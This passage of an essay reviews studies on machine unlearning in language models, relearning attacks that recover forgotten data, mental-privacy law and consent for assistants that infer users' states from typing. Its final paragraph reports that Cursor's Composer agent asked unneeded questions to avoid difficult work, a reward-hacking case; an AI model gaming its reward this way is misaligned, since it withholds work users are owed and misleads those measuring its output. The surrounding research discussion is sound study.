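Deleting a log doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. The reliable way to remove the log's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result at lower cost by adjusting the existing weights so that the model loses particular information but keeps its other abilities.

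*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested whether such methods delete information or only hide it. An attacker retrains the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then tests it on others that can't be inferred from the first. For information from the model's original training, the attack recovered at least 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning, whichever unlearning method had been used. Retraining on unrelated facts couldn't have restored the information if it had been deleted.

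Unlearning methods had improved by 2026 but still did not delete data reliably. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that a simple calculation on a model's internal activity could still recover information about the forgotten data after unlearning had apparently succeeded. Models that kept more of this information were more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data. An attacker may not need access to the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) summarizes work in which people extracted forgotten information by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language.

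*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that unlearned knowledge can return because existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal activity (the directions in which it varies most), and retraining easily reverses those changes. The paper's method targets the minor components instead. In tests on three datasets, two of them about dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, it significantly reduced how much knowledge came back after retraining.

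*BLADE* (2026) reports a score of 0.970 out of 1 on a test in which a model must forget 1% of a set of facts about fictional authors. The next best method scored 0.828. Both methods still did worse when the researchers retrained the models on the forgotten material. This attack is weaker evidence than the one from 2024, because retraining on the same facts also teaches them to the model again.

Unlearning can expose the data it was meant to protect. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) cites attacks that reconstruct deleted data by comparing the model before and after unlearning. The risk is greater for models with downloadable weights, since anyone may have kept the old version.

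These studies removed facts and texts, not typing behaviour. If a company rewarded a model for answers that hesitant typists accepted, the model would learn a habit from many people's reactions. Removing one person's logs would hardly change that habit, and there might be no particular fact to test for. Until unlearning is more reliable, a company can keep a promise to forget typing data only by leaving it out of training.

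### Mental privacy and the case for personalization

Park and colleagues recommend that future systems process typing data on the device, secure whatever they transmit, and limit how much behavioural data they share between users. A version of their system that followed this advice would estimate the user's level there and send only one of the five labels. The user's rated examples could stay on the device too. The assistant would still receive a judgement about the user, so Magee and colleagues' warning about transmitted conclusions would also apply.

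Magee and colleagues want the law to protect "cognitive biometric data", which they define as brain recordings and other biometric or sensor data, such as heart rate and eye movements, that software could process to infer mental states. They don't discuss typing, but key timings would fit the definition if a regulator treated them as biometric. Discarded words probably wouldn't, although they can reveal a thought more directly than any timing.

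They propose opt-in consent, collection only for a stated purpose, rights to see, correct and delete data, and strong security. They chose these protections because most privacy laws already contain them. In a survey of 23 jurisdictions, 17 required notice and opt-in consent for sensitive data, 22 limited collection, 22 granted rights over the data, and all 23 required security. They note that the right to correct data is more meaningful for conclusions than for raw signals. A user can usefully dispute the label "novice" but not a 94-millisecond key press.

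*Mental privacy*, an article about neuroscience and law, goes further, arguing that if thought is inviolable, the data that reveals it should be too, partly because brain signals expose things people don't consciously recognize. Typing rhythm is also partly involuntary, but the results on stress show that it is a far weaker guide to mental states, so the argument applies to it less strongly. A company can still harm users by trusting a weak signal.

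*Brain Data in Context* (2024) argues that treating brain data as exceptional could weaken efforts to pass stronger general privacy laws. Typing supports that objection, because a law limited to neural sensors would not cover keystrokes, and one limited to keystrokes would not cover the same conclusion drawn from a sent message. Ienca and Farahany share part of this concern. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, they fear that laws protect raw nerve data but not the inferences companies draw by combining it with other records.

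International guidance has moved towards the broader approach. On 12 November 2025, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*). According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), the recommendation protects neural data and also information that could reveal mental states.

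Defenders of personalization can answer that constant questions and ratings also burden users. Wang and colleagues make this point about training, noting that explicit ratings interrupt people and cost money to collect, while implicit feedback accumulates during normal use. Magee and colleagues accept that limits on collection might slow innovation, and they would let companies use the data to improve products if users actively agree. They therefore disagree with companies mostly about defaults and who should have to change them.

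The dispute depends largely on how much typing data adds to what an assistant already has. People might reasonably accept some risk if it greatly improved answers, but Park and colleagues found a modest improvement over text alone, and other data can provide the same convenience. Commercial incentives also count against broad permission. Axios reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI are exploring advertising in chatbots, which would reward them for keeping people talking. A signal that a user is tired or unsure could help an assistant choose a gentler explanation, but it could equally help time an offer.

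### Consent and asking

Opt-in consent is better than silent collection, but it works only if people understand what they are agreeing to. Users can't tell from "We collect typing patterns" that the data might identify them or support a guess about their health. Magee and colleagues criticize forms that people click through without reading, and propose consent that users can change at any time. They also object to companies that require people to share data in order to use a service. An assistant could meet that objection by giving people who refuse the same answers and features, except those that depend on typing data. It could also ask a sample of consenting users to explain what the app records, since their consent would mean little if most of them couldn't.

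Consent also changes the data. Krzemińska and colleagues cite research in which people who knew that a system was analysing them adjusted how they communicated. Those who opt in may also differ from those who refuse, so a model trained on their typing could work worse for everyone else. These are problems for the company, but they don't justify collecting the data secretly.

Asking the user avoids much of this, and it satisfied the students in Park and colleagues' study at least as well as inference did. It also works for people who dictate or paste their questions and so leave no useful typing record. It works less well for deciding when to interrupt, because asking also interrupts the user.

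An assistant should ask a question when the reply would change its answer, but training can spoil that judgement. The reward used to train Cursor's Composer agent did not penalize questions, so the agent asked them to avoid difficult work. Cursor noticed because the number of edits kept falling. An ordinary chat may have no similar measure, and a company that rewards its assistant for continued conversation could easily mistake extra questions for interest in the user.
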